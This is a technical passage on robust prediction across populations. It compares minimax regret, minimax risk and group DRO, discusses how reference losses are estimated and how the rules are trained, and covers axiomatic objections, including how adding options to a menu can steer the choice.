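The increase can come close to the bound when there are few rules to choose from. Suppose Rule 1 has regrets of 0.10 on A and 0 on B, and Rule 2 has regrets of 0 on A and 0.19 on B. If B's reference is 0.10 too high, Rule 2's worst regret appears to be 0.09, so the chooser prefers it to Rule 1. The chosen rule's true worst regret is then 0.19, compared with 0.10 for Rule 1.

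Errors in the references matter less if the chooser can restrict the populations' probabilities to a range. With the earlier range of 0.1 to 0.3 for B's probability, minimax regret still gives θ = 0.3 unless B's reference is more than 0.4 too high. Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2022), in *Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts*, derive such a range from the populations' shares in the training data. With more data, the range narrows and their rule approaches the one with the lowest average loss, which doesn't depend on the references. Their method assumes that the rule will be applied to the populations in the proportions that generated the training data, so it offers little to a chooser who doubts that those proportions will hold.

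### Training losses as references

Agarwal and Zhang fit the best rule to each population's training cases and subtract that rule's loss on the same cases. Because the reference and the shared rule's loss come from the same patients, a run of unusual outcomes raises both, and the increase mostly cancels in the subtraction. It would not cancel if the reference came from an older study. If the noise is normally distributed with variance 1, the best rule's average squared error in a sample of 200 patients typically differs from 1 by about 0.1, and with the older reference, d would include this difference.

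However, a fitted rule also matches chance patterns in its training data, so its training loss is too low an estimate of the best achievable loss. For a correct linear model with p coefficients, n cases and noise variance v, the minimum training loss averages v(1 − p/n). With 20 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, this is 0.99 for a hospital with 2,000 patients and 0.50 for one with 40. A rule that was exactly right for both hospitals would appear to have a regret of 0.01 at the large one and 0.50 at the small one. Training would pull it towards the small hospital's fitted model, which partly reflects chance. Agarwal and Zhang's bounds allow for this error, which shrinks as the data grow.

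The method fails for models that can fit every training case, because their minimum training loss is about zero in every group. Subtracting it changes almost nothing, so minimax regret on the training data is effectively the same as group DRO, however much the groups differ in noise. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with photographs, the networks came close to fitting every training case.

### Held-out losses as references

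Scoring each population's model on held-out patients overestimates the best achievable loss, because a model fitted to limited data does worse on new patients than the best possible model. Suppose the small hospital fits its 20 coefficients to 32 of its 40 patients and scores the model on the other eight. If the inputs are normally distributed, the held-out loss averages about 2.8, although the best achievable loss is 1. For the large hospital, it averages 1.01. Using the held-out loss as the reference would therefore hide the small hospital's regret, which the training loss exaggerated.

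*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces* reduces this problem by trying 14 candidate models for each group. They include a constant forecast, which needs hardly any data, and models that also learn from other groups' patients. The researchers then use *nested cross-validation*:

1. Split the group's training patients into five parts and set one part aside.
2. Choose a candidate using only the other four parts, by training every candidate on two thirds of those patients and scoring it on the remaining third, three times over.
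3. Train the chosen candidate on all four parts and record its losses on the patients set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the five parts and average the losses.

Choosing and scoring a model on the same patients would make the reference too low, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually below that model's true loss. If 14 equally good candidates had independent scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest score would be about 0.085 too low on average. Proposition 3 in the same study shows that the nested estimate avoids this, since on average it is no lower than the best loss any candidate could reach.

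The researchers then lower the estimate by a margin, because a reference that is too high would hide a group's regret. They find the margin with the bootstrap, drawing 4,000 new samples with replacement from the group's held-out losses and measuring how much the average varies. The margin is wider for smaller groups, so it tilts training towards those with few patients. Part of the margin may be unnecessary, because it also covers the effect of unusual outcomes, which raise the training loss and the reference together.

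### Results on medical records

The same study uses three sets of medical records to compare group DRO with training on regret. The study's full model also has *anchors*, which pull together its internal representations of patients with the same outcome. The results below are without anchors, so the two methods differ only in their objective.

NHANES is a health survey of 17,005 American adults. The task is to predict cardiovascular disease, and the groups differ in how much of the assessment people completed. Fed-Heart covers 920 patients from four hospitals, and the task is to predict heart disease. EMBED contains 128,680 breast-exam records in six groups with different sets of images, and the task is to predict breast density. For EMBED, the researchers used a simpler cross-validation without a margin. The table reports apparent regret, which is the log loss minus the reference, because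 the true regret is unknown.

| Data | Range of references | Worst loss, group DRO | Worst loss, training on regret | Worst apparent regret, group DRO | Worst apparent regret, training on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | 0.242 to 0.279 | 0.547 | 0.541 | 0.275 | 0.264 |
| Fed-Heart | 0.076 to 0.421 | 0.589 | 0.558 | 0.197 | 0.276 |
| EMBED | 0.587 to 0.897 | 1.049 | 1.057 | 0.177 | 0.165 |

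The study reports no significance tests for these comparisons, and the differences for NHANES and EMBED are small. The theory predicts a near tie for NHANES, where the references lie within 0.04 of each other.

The NHANES losses are surprisingly high, however. About 10.5 per cent of participants have the disease, and forecasting that rate for everyone would give an average loss of about 0.34, well below 0.54. The losses are probably high because every method gave extra weight to patients with the disease during training, which pushes the forecasts up. Much of the apparent regret would then come from this weighting and not from a conflict between groups. If the weighting raises the loss by similar amounts in all three groups, it has little effect on which group counts as the worst.

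The researchers also designed a version of NHANES in which each group used different information, so that the references ranged from 0.251 to 0.323. The margins were at most 0.034. Training on regret gave a worst apparent regret of 0.295 without anchors and 0.278 with them, while the better of the two group DRO versions gave 0.284. Even with fairly reliable references, the choice of objective made little difference here.

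In Fed-Heart, the margin lowered the reference for the smallest hospital, in Switzerland with 123 patients, from 0.238 to 0.076. Training on regret then did clearly worse than group DRO on apparent regret. The researchers attribute this to unreliable references for the smallest hospitals. This may be right, but a reference that is too low should direct more training towards Switzerland and reduce its loss. The reported figures imply that its loss was higher after training on regret (about 0.35) than after group DRO (about 0.27). The extra weight may have made the network fit chance patterns in Switzerland's training data, which covered fewer than 100 patients.

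The tuning may have contributed too. For every method, the researchers chose how fast the group weights change by minimizing the worst-group raw loss on validation patients. Training on regret did better than group DRO by that measure (0.558 against 0.589).

These scores cannot be used to check whether the references are accurate, because they are calculated from those references. If Switzerland's reference were the original estimate of 0.238, its apparent regret would be about 0.11 after training on regret and 0.04 after group DRO, instead of 0.28 and 0.20. Group DRO would still do better in Switzerland, because the same reference is subtracted from both losses, but a different hospital might have the highest apparent regret.

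Results from one of the other hospitals also show directly that an estimate before the margin can be too high. The estimate there was 0.567, but the shared model's average loss was at most 0.558.

### What the benchmark hides

Even a perfectly estimated reference loss may be the wrong one to use. Regret against the best linear rule leaves out any error that a richer set of rules could remove. Suppose the lowest loss any linear model can reach is 0.20 at each of two hospitals. At hospital A, all of this loss is noise. At hospital B, only 0.05 is noise, and the other 0.15 arises because the true relationship is curved.

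Using the Bayes risk as the reference would reveal the problem but could make the choice of linear rule worse. B's reference would fall to 0.05, leaving 0.15 of regret that no linear rule can remove. The formula above then gives d = 0.15, so the service would move from θ = 0.5 to 0.575, raising the regret at A to seek an improvement that no rule on its menu can achieve. It is therefore better to use the best rule on the menu as the benchmark when choosing a rule, and the Bayes risk when deciding whether to enlarge the menu.

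The Bayes risk is also harder to estimate. If many patients have identical records, the variation in their outcomes measures the noise directly. With detailed records, hardly any two patients are alike, so the service can only try more models. Apart from sampling error, the lowest held-out loss it finds is an upper limit on the Bayes risk, but a model nobody has tried might do better. The 14 candidates in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces* include other kinds of model than the one the researchers finally train, so their references lie somewhere between the two benchmarks.

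Both benchmarks also depend on the recorded inputs. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example introduced the antibody test, which lowers the hospital's noise from 0.25 to 0.09, but the service kept the old reference. A model that ignored the test result would still appear to have no regret, although its true regret would now be 0.16. The service therefore has to re-estimate the references whenever a hospital changes what it records.

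### The training algorithm

Once it has the references, the service still has to find the rule with the smallest worst regret. Agarwal and Zhang do this by repeatedly fitting a rule to a weighted average of the losses:

1. Fit a separate rule to each population and record its loss as the reference.
2. Give every population the same weight.
3. Fit one shared rule that minimises the weighted average loss.
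4. Subtract the references from the shared rule's losses, and raise the weights of the populations where the difference is large.
5. Return to step 3, and after the last round combine the rules from all the rounds.

Step 4 multiplies each weight by e raised to the power η times the population's regret, where η is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the earlier example, the two populations have best coefficients 0 and 1 and average squared inputs 1 and 4. Their regrets are θ² and 4(1 − θ)², so minimax regret gives θ = 2/3. With η = 1 and exact references, the algorithm almost reaches this rule in four rounds.

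| Round | Weight on B | θ | Regret on A | Regret on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.382 | 0.712 | 0.507 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 0.342 | 0.675 | 0.455 | 0.423 |
| 4 | 0.334 | 0.668 | 0.446 | 0.442 |

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. After T rounds with m populations, the optimisation error is at most 2B√(ln m / T), where B is the largest weight on any training case in any population. For ten groups of equal size, B is 10, and guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes about nine million rounds. Agarwal and Zhang suggest n² rounds for n training cases, so that the optimisation error is no larger than the sampling error. Each round requires a complete refit and a calculation for every population.

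### Cheaper ways to compute the rule

*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids the complete refits. Its algorithm trains the shared model and a separate model for each population at the same time. At each step, it draws one case from every population and adjusts all the models slightly. It then updates each population's weight using the difference between the shared model's loss and the separate model's loss on the same case.

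The separate models are poor at first, so the references start too high and the estimated regrets too low. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the expected losses are convex, this bias shrinks fast enough to keep the overall convergence rate nearly optimal. After t steps, the error is of order 1/√t, apart from logarithmic factors. The method requires one additional model per population.

When there are too many populations for this, Zhang and colleagues suggest using a single reference model for all of them, such as the one with the lowest average loss across the populations. Taken literally, this choice would make the method return the reference model, just as maximin explained variance returns a baseline inside the convex hull. No other model on the same menu has a lower average loss, so none can have a lower loss on every population. A model's largest excess loss over the reference model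 is therefore never below zero, and the reference model achieves zero. To get a different model, the chooser has to take the reference model from a different menu or select it in another way.

*Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) first estimates each group's minimum training loss and then solves the minimax problem with those estimates. It reduces the randomness of each step by periodically calculating the exact gradient on all the data. The table applies the theoretical rates to ten groups with 10,000 cases each. It leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors, so it compares the number of calculations only roughly.

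| Target error | Agarwal and Zhang | Zhang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 billion | 230,000 | 150,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.2 trillion | 23 million | 1.5 million |

Yu and colleagues' approach has a large advantage only at the smaller target. With 10,000 cases per group, the sampling error is often around 0.01, so the extra precision may not help new patients much.

For squared error, *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* avoids computing the minimum losses separately. If we change a rule's prediction from h(x) to h(x) + f(x), the loss on one case falls by

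$$(y-h(x))^2 - (y-h(x)-f(x))^2 = 2\,(y-h(x))\,f(x) - f(x)^2.$$

A rule's regret on a population is the largest average reduction in loss that any allowed change to the rule can achieve there. The algorithm therefore has an adversary search for the most useful correction to the current rule and does not need a stored reference. For linear models, a formula gives the best correction, so each round needs only one slow matrix inversion, however many populations there are. For general convex menus, the method still needs a separate adversary for every population and saves little computation.

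The researchers also tried a neural-network version on the celebrity photographs, with one adversary network for all four groups. It took about 7.5 hours. Minimax regret took 12.5 hours, including 7.5 hours to fit the four references, and group DRO took 4.8 hours.

The new method saved time, but its average accuracy was about three percentage points below that of minimax regret on both the standard photographs and a noisy version of the data. On the standard photographs, the largest shortfall from a group's best accuracy was 13.3 points for the new method and 10.0 for both minimax regret and group DRO. On the noisy version, it was 10.0 points for the new method and for minimax regret, but 28.9 for group DRO. The new method is therefore a reasonable way to save time when noise differs between groups, if some loss of average accuracy is acceptable.

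Under squared error, the earlier formula from Wang and colleagues for averaging the hospitals' models also does not require the references, because it uses only the fitted models' predictions. When every mixture of the hospitals is possible, finding the weights is a quadratic program, which existing software solves quickly. Small hospitals are still a problem, because chance errors can make their fitted models look further from the others than they are.

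The calculation becomes much harder if the service restricts the mixtures to an arbitrary convex set, for example because it knows roughly what share of the new hospital's patients will resemble those of each source. Wang and colleagues show that finding the minimax-regret rule is then *NP-hard* in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size.

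For a fixed rule, the expected loss changes linearly with the hospitals' shares in the mixture, so the worst mixture is easy to find. The mixture with the largest regret is harder to find because the benchmark, the best achievable loss, also changes with the shares. This makes regret a curved function of the shares, with its largest value at an extreme point of the set of possible mixtures. If every mixture is possible, the extreme points are the individual hospitals. There are infinitely many if the set has a curved boundary. With two or three hospitals, the service can approximate the boundary by checking a fine grid of mixtures, but the number of grid points grows rapidly with the number of hospitals.

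## Whether the choice may depend on which other rules are available

Adding a better rule for a population, or removing the best one, changes the best achievable loss on that population. Under minimax regret, a rule that nobody uses can therefore change which of the other rules is chosen. Critics have objected to this since the 1950s. Minimax risk avoids this problem but violates a different condition that minimax regret satisfies.

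### A choice that reverses

The three rules in Agarwal and Zhang's example of a lopsided trade show how this happens. Their losses are 0, 0.50 and 0.51 on population 1, and 1, 0.90 and 0.40 on population 2. The table gives their regrets on each population, for each menu.

| Menu | Best achievable losses | Regrets, Rule 1 | Regrets, Rule 2 | Regrets, Rule 3 | Minimax regret picks | Minimax risk picks |
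|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0, 0.40 | 0, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.51, 0 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
| Rules 1 and 2 | 0, 0.90 | 0, 0.10 | 0.50, 0 | | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Rules 2 and 3 | 0.50, 0.40 | | 0, 0.50 | 0.01, 0 | Rule 3 | Rule 3 |
| Rules 1 and 3 | 0, 0.40 | 0, 0.60 | | 0.51, 0 | Rule 3 | Rule 3 |

Minimax regret selects Rule 2 when all three rules are available, but it selects Rule 1 if Rule 3 is removed and Rule 3 if Rule 1 is removed. It therefore selects Rule 2 over the others only when both are available. Minimax risk scores each rule by its own worst loss, which is 1 for Rule 1, 0.9 for Rule 2 and 0.51 for Rule 3. These scores do not depend on which other rules are available, so Rule 3 always ranks above Rule 2, and Rule 2 above Rule 1.

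Agarwal and Zhang, who prefer Rule 3 here, say that both criteria easily disregard Rule 1 because it does so badly on population 2. Neither criterion picks it, but minimax regret picks Rule 2 when Rule 1 is available and Rule 3 when it isn't. Without Rule 1, the lowest achievable loss on population 1 is 0.50, and Rule 3's regret there is only 0.01. With Rule 1 available, Rule 3's regret there is 0.51, just above Rule 2's worst regret.

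No single ranking of the rules can produce these choices. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same point with a player who is indifferent among three actions but, when one is removed, prefers one of the remaining two.

Having many rules to choose from, or even a continuous range of them, doesn't prevent the problem. In the earlier linear example, the regrets are θ² on A and (1 − θ)² on B, and the minimax regret choice among all values between 0 and 1 is θ = 0.5. If the service rules out every value below 0.3, the lowest achievable loss on A rises from 0 to 0.09. The minimax regret choice then moves to about 0.545, although 0.5 is still available.

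### Chernoff's objection

Minimax regret violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that adding a rule to the menu never change the ranking of the rules already on it. In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff called this violation a very serious objection to minimax regret. According to Manski, Chernoff felt that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest, but did not explain why.

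Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, attributes to Chernoff the fuller argument that the final choice can depend on how the chooser eliminates the options. In the example above, a committee that compares the rules two at a time ends with Rule 3, whatever order it uses, but one that compares all three at once picks Rule 2.

Dependence on the available options can also disrupt a plan carried out over time. Hayashi describes an investor who must sell a stock by the end of two periods. In the first period, the price rises by 5 or falls by 7. After a fall, it rises by 11 or falls by 9. At the start, the minimax-regret plan is to hold the stock and sell it if the price falls. Selling after a fall gives a loss of 7, while holding leads to an overall gain of 4 or loss of 16.

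When the investor makes the plan, selling immediately for no loss is still possible. Against that option, the largest regret from holding on after a fall is 16, compared with 11 from selling, so the investor plans to sell if the price falls. Once the price has fallen, the investor can no longer sell at the original price. The largest regret from holding on drops to 9, while the largest from selling is still 11, so the investor abandons the plan and holds on. Hayashi proves that a chooser can be fully consistent over time only if the choice never depends on which other options are available.

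This is a good objection for a health service that shortlists models one year and chooses from the shortlist the next, but it matters less to a service that trains a single model from a fixed class.

### Adding a constant to one population's losses

Minimax risk violates a different condition, that adding the same amount to every rule's loss on one population should not change the choice. Noise adds such an amount on each population, and the amount can differ between populations. In the example, Rule 1 predicts population 1 perfectly, so that population has no noise. If the hospital started to measure outcomes there less precisely, all three rules' losses on that population would rise by the same amount. The increase cancels when regret is calculated, so the choice under minimax regret would stay the same.

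| Added to losses on population 1 | Worst loss, Rule 1 | Worst loss, Rule 2 | Worst loss, Rule 3 | Minimax risk picks | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.51 | Rule 3 | Rule 2 |
| 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 | Rule 2 | Rule 2 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.11 | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |

Noise on one population can therefore make any of the three rules the minimax risk choice, just as removing rules can make any of them the minimax regret choice.

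A chooser who follows minimax risk can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a fair coin toss will decide whether the service uses its chosen rule or an existing procedure, whose loss is 1.2 on population 1 and 0 on population 2. Before the toss, the worst expected losses are 0.60 for Rule 1, 0.85 for Rule 2 and 0.855 for Rule 3, so the service chooses Rule 1 under minimax risk. If the toss then comes out for the chosen rule, the service would prefer Rule 3. Under minimax regret, it would choose Rule 2 both before and after the toss.

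Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, call the existing procedure's loss in such a case an "inevitable risk", because the choice of rule cannot affect it. They suggest reading the condition that this loss should not influence the choice as a kind of time consistency. A critic who rejects minimax regret for being inconsistent over time therefore has a similar reason to reject minimax risk.

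### Which conditions conflict

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), a RAND memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954, compares criteria of this kind by their axioms. One axiom, *column linearity*, says that adding a constant to every payoff in one state of the world should not change the ranking. Puppe and Schlag find little intuitive appeal in it. Following Chernoff, they use the *independence* axiom, which says that mixing every option with the same fixed alternative, as the coin does above, should not change the ranking. In prediction, however, column linearity has a plain meaning, because noise adds the same constant to every rule's loss.

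Puppe and Schlag begin with six conditions that both criteria satisfy:

- The chooser can rank any two rules on a menu, and the ranking is transitive.
- The names of the rules and populations don't matter.
- A rule with a lower loss on every population ranks higher.
- A half-and-half mixture of two equally good rules is at least as good as either.
- A ranking that holds as the losses approach some limit also holds at the limit.
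- Listing a population twice changes nothing.

Minimax risk is the only criterion that satisfies these six conditions plus independence of irrelevant alternatives and Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence. Minimax regret is the only one that satisfies the six plus full independence and a weaker form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this weaker form, adding a rule leaves the ranking of the others unchanged if the new rule is not the unique best on any population.

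Full independence implies certainty-independence, and independence of irrelevant alternatives implies the weaker menu condition. A criterion that satisfied the six conditions and both stronger ones would therefore have to be both minimax risk and minimax regret. The two criteria differ, so no such criterion exists.

| Condition | Minimax risk | Minimax regret | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
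| Adding any rule leaves the ranking of the others unchanged | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding a rule that is nowhere the unique best leaves it unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a constant to one population's losses changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Listing a population twice changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No |

Averaging the losses with equal weights satisfies the first and third conditions, but listing one of two hospitals twice then raises its weight from 1/2 to 2/3. Fixed weights, such as a Bayesian's probabilities, avoid this but treat the hospitals differently. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) describes the same conflict starting from expected utility, which satisfies both full independence and menu independence. The maxmin criterion keeps menu independence and weakens full independence, while minimax regret does the reverse.

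Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that other ways of combining regrets, besides taking the maximum, also let the choice depend on which other options are available. Suppose a planner ranks three or more options by a continuous function of their regrets that never falls when a regret rises. If the ranking also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the planner must be minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. When a third option has the lowest cost in one scenario, reducing that cost raises the other two options' regrets there by the same amount. Independence requires the ranking of those two options to stay the same after every such shift, which happens only if the planner ranks options by a weighted average of their regrets.

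*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats failures of independence of irrelevant alternatives as the sign that a person perceives *ambiguity*, meaning that they have not settled on one probability for each state. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) restates the axioms, which include independence and a version of the weaker menu condition. In the example, that version allows Rule 2 to be chosen, even though it is best on neither population. It does not allow adding Rule 2 to change the choice between Rules 1 and 3.

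*Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) gives axioms for a wider family of criteria that allow the chooser to judge some states more likely than others. One member minimises the largest expected regret over a set of probability distributions over the states. Puppe and Schlag note that this criterion becomes ordinary minimax regret when the set contains every distribution, and expected utility when it contains only one.

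These results support minimax regret only for someone who finds the independence axiom more compelling than independence of irrelevant alternatives. That preference is reasonable when populations differ mainly in noise and the class of models is settled, but the opposite preference is more reasonable when the noise is similar everywhere and which rules should be available is open to dispute.

Puppe and Schlag's theorem also assumes that the possible payoffs in different states overlap. In one of their examples, the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in a bad state and 10, 20 and 25 in a good one. Act 1 pays 0 in the bad state and 20 in the good one, and Act 2 pays 1 and 10. Maximin picks Act 2, which pays 1 more in the bad state but 10 less in the good one. Someone who ignored the bad state and picked Act 1 would still satisfy all of Milnor's axioms for maximin, because the condition about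 names doesn't restrict the choice when the two states share no payoffs.

This weakens the axiomatic argument for minimax risk in the situation its critics object to most, where one hospital is so noisy that every possible loss there exceeds every possible loss elsewhere. Milnor's axioms don't require the chooser to pick a rule by its losses at that hospital alone. The axioms for minimax regret also allow more than one criterion in that situation, so they don't support minimax regret exclusively either.

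### What an unused rule tells the chooser

Defenders of minimax regret reply that the available options are relevant. Hayashi explains that a choice is wrong in some state if another available option would have been better there, so not choosing an unavailable option cannot be wrong. On this view, Rule 1 is a reasonable choice when Rule 3 is missing, because its regret on population 2 is only 0.10, compared with 0.60 when Rule 3 is available.

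A related reply is that the service learns from Rule 3 that a loss of 0.40 on population 2 is achievable. But this supports a different reference, one that stays at 0.40 even if a legal check rules out Rule 3, because the service still knows that this loss was possible. With that reference, the service keeps choosing Rule 2 and the reversal does not occur. Hayashi's investor would also have stuck to the plan if the original references had stayed in place.

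Neither reply explains why having Rule 1 available should make Rule 2 better than Rule 3. Rules 2 and 3 both do about 0.50 worse than Rule 1 on population 1, which is no reason to prefer either of them. But under minimax regret, this shared shortfall makes population 1 the worst one for Rule 3, so Rule 3's advantage of 0.50 on population 2 no longer counts. The shortfall affects minimax regret in the same way that noise affects minimax risk.

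Manski argues that violating the axiom matters only if it reduces welfare, and cites the economist Amartya Sen's view that such axioms are not in themselves a sound basis for judging a criterion. He adds that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. This is true, but it is a low standard, because a unique minimax-risk choice is never dominated either. Rule 3 fails to dominate Rule 2 only because Rule 2's loss on population 1 is 0.01 lower.

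Anderson and Zachary test the effect on welfare more directly. They drew costs at random between 0 and 1 for three options in each of two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.343 under minimax risk and 0.329 under minimax regret. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost across the two scenarios gives the lowest possible figure, 0.325. Violating the axiom therefore did little harm on average in this set-up. But the costs were independent draws, so the test doesn't cover menus that someone has designed to influence the choice.

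### Steering the choice through the menu

Anderson and Zachary show that someone can exploit minimax regret by adding an option that the planner will not choose. If an existing option is the unique best in one scenario, adding a suitable new option can make the existing one the minimax-regret choice. The new option is extremely cheap in that scenario and as expensive as the worst existing option in every other scenario.

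They also give an example with three projects, X, Y and Z, where the planner can approve any combination. A negative cost is a profit, and the costs of approved projects add up.

| Scenario | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Cost of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −2 |

When X, Y and Z are all available, a planner using minimax regret approves only Y, with a worst regret of 2. If Z's backers withdraw it, the planner approves X and Y, with a worst regret of 1. A company that wants to block X could therefore propose Z without expecting to build it. This concern is practical because National Grid, the British electricity network operator, uses minimax regret to choose reinforcement projects each year.

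In prediction, adding rules has less scope to change the choice. Suppose a modeller adds a Rule 4 to the three-rule example, with a loss of 1 on population 1 and 0.38 on population 2. Rule 2's regret on population 2 rises to 0.52, while Rule 3's worst regret stays at 0.51, so the choice moves to Rule 3. But no added rule can lead to Rule 1 being chosen. Anderson and Zachary's method would require an added rule with a loss of −0.6 on population 1, and squared error cannot be negative. More generally, a new rule cannot lower a population's benchmark below its Bayes risk, so additions have little effect if the available rules already include one that is nearly the best possible for each population.

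The earlier bound on errors in the references also applies when the set of available rules changes. Let s be the largest change in any population's benchmark minus the smallest, counting a fall as negative. If the old choice is still available, the new choice's worst regret, measured against the old benchmarks, exceeds the old choice's by at most s. Adding Rule 4 gives s = 0.02 and raises the worst regret by 0.01, while removing Rule 3 gives s = 0.50 and raises it by 0.10. Removing a good specialist model can therefore raise the worst regret more than adding a model that is slightly better than the rest.

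As a partial remedy, Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each option against the median option in each scenario instead of the best. Adding one extreme option then has much less influence, although adding several near-copies of an option could still move the median. The remedy doesn't help with the three rules above, because Rule 2 is still the choice.

Minimax risk can be steered in other ways. A hospital that records outcomes carelessly adds noise to its losses, which may give it more influence over the shared model. Both criteria are also sensitive to which populations someone includes. Anderson and Zachary prove that if n numbers describe a rule, the losses or regrets are convex, and the solutions are unique, then at most n + 1 of the scenarios (here, populations) determine the choice. Under these conditions, two hospitals out of a hundred can determine a rule that has one coefficient.

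### Fixing the menu or the benchmark

Learners usually fix the class of models before they see any losses, as Agarwal and Zhang do, so nobody can change the class in response to the results, and the reversals don't arise during training. But someone still has to choose the class. Two teams with the same records could choose different rules, even if both rules are available to both teams, because one team's class also includes a specialist model for a single hospital. A service can check how much this matters by repeating the calculation with a few reasonable classes.

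Another reply is to use the Bayes risk as the benchmark. Each rule's score then depends only on its own losses and a fixed number for each population, so adding or removing other rules cannot change the ranking. Subtracting the Bayes risk still cancels the noise in each population. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem's criteria use only the table of losses and the Bayes risks are additional information.

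A fixed benchmark makes the choices consistent but not necessarily better. Suppose the Bayes risks in the three-rule example are 0 and 0.40. If only Rules 2 and 3 are available, their worst regrets are 0.50 and 0.51, so the service picks Rule 2 and makes the same lopsided trade as before. If the benchmark were the best available rule, the service would pick Rule 3 and avoid that trade. The Bayes risk is also hard to estimate, and it depends on which inputs the hospitals record, so whoever decides what to record can still influence the result.
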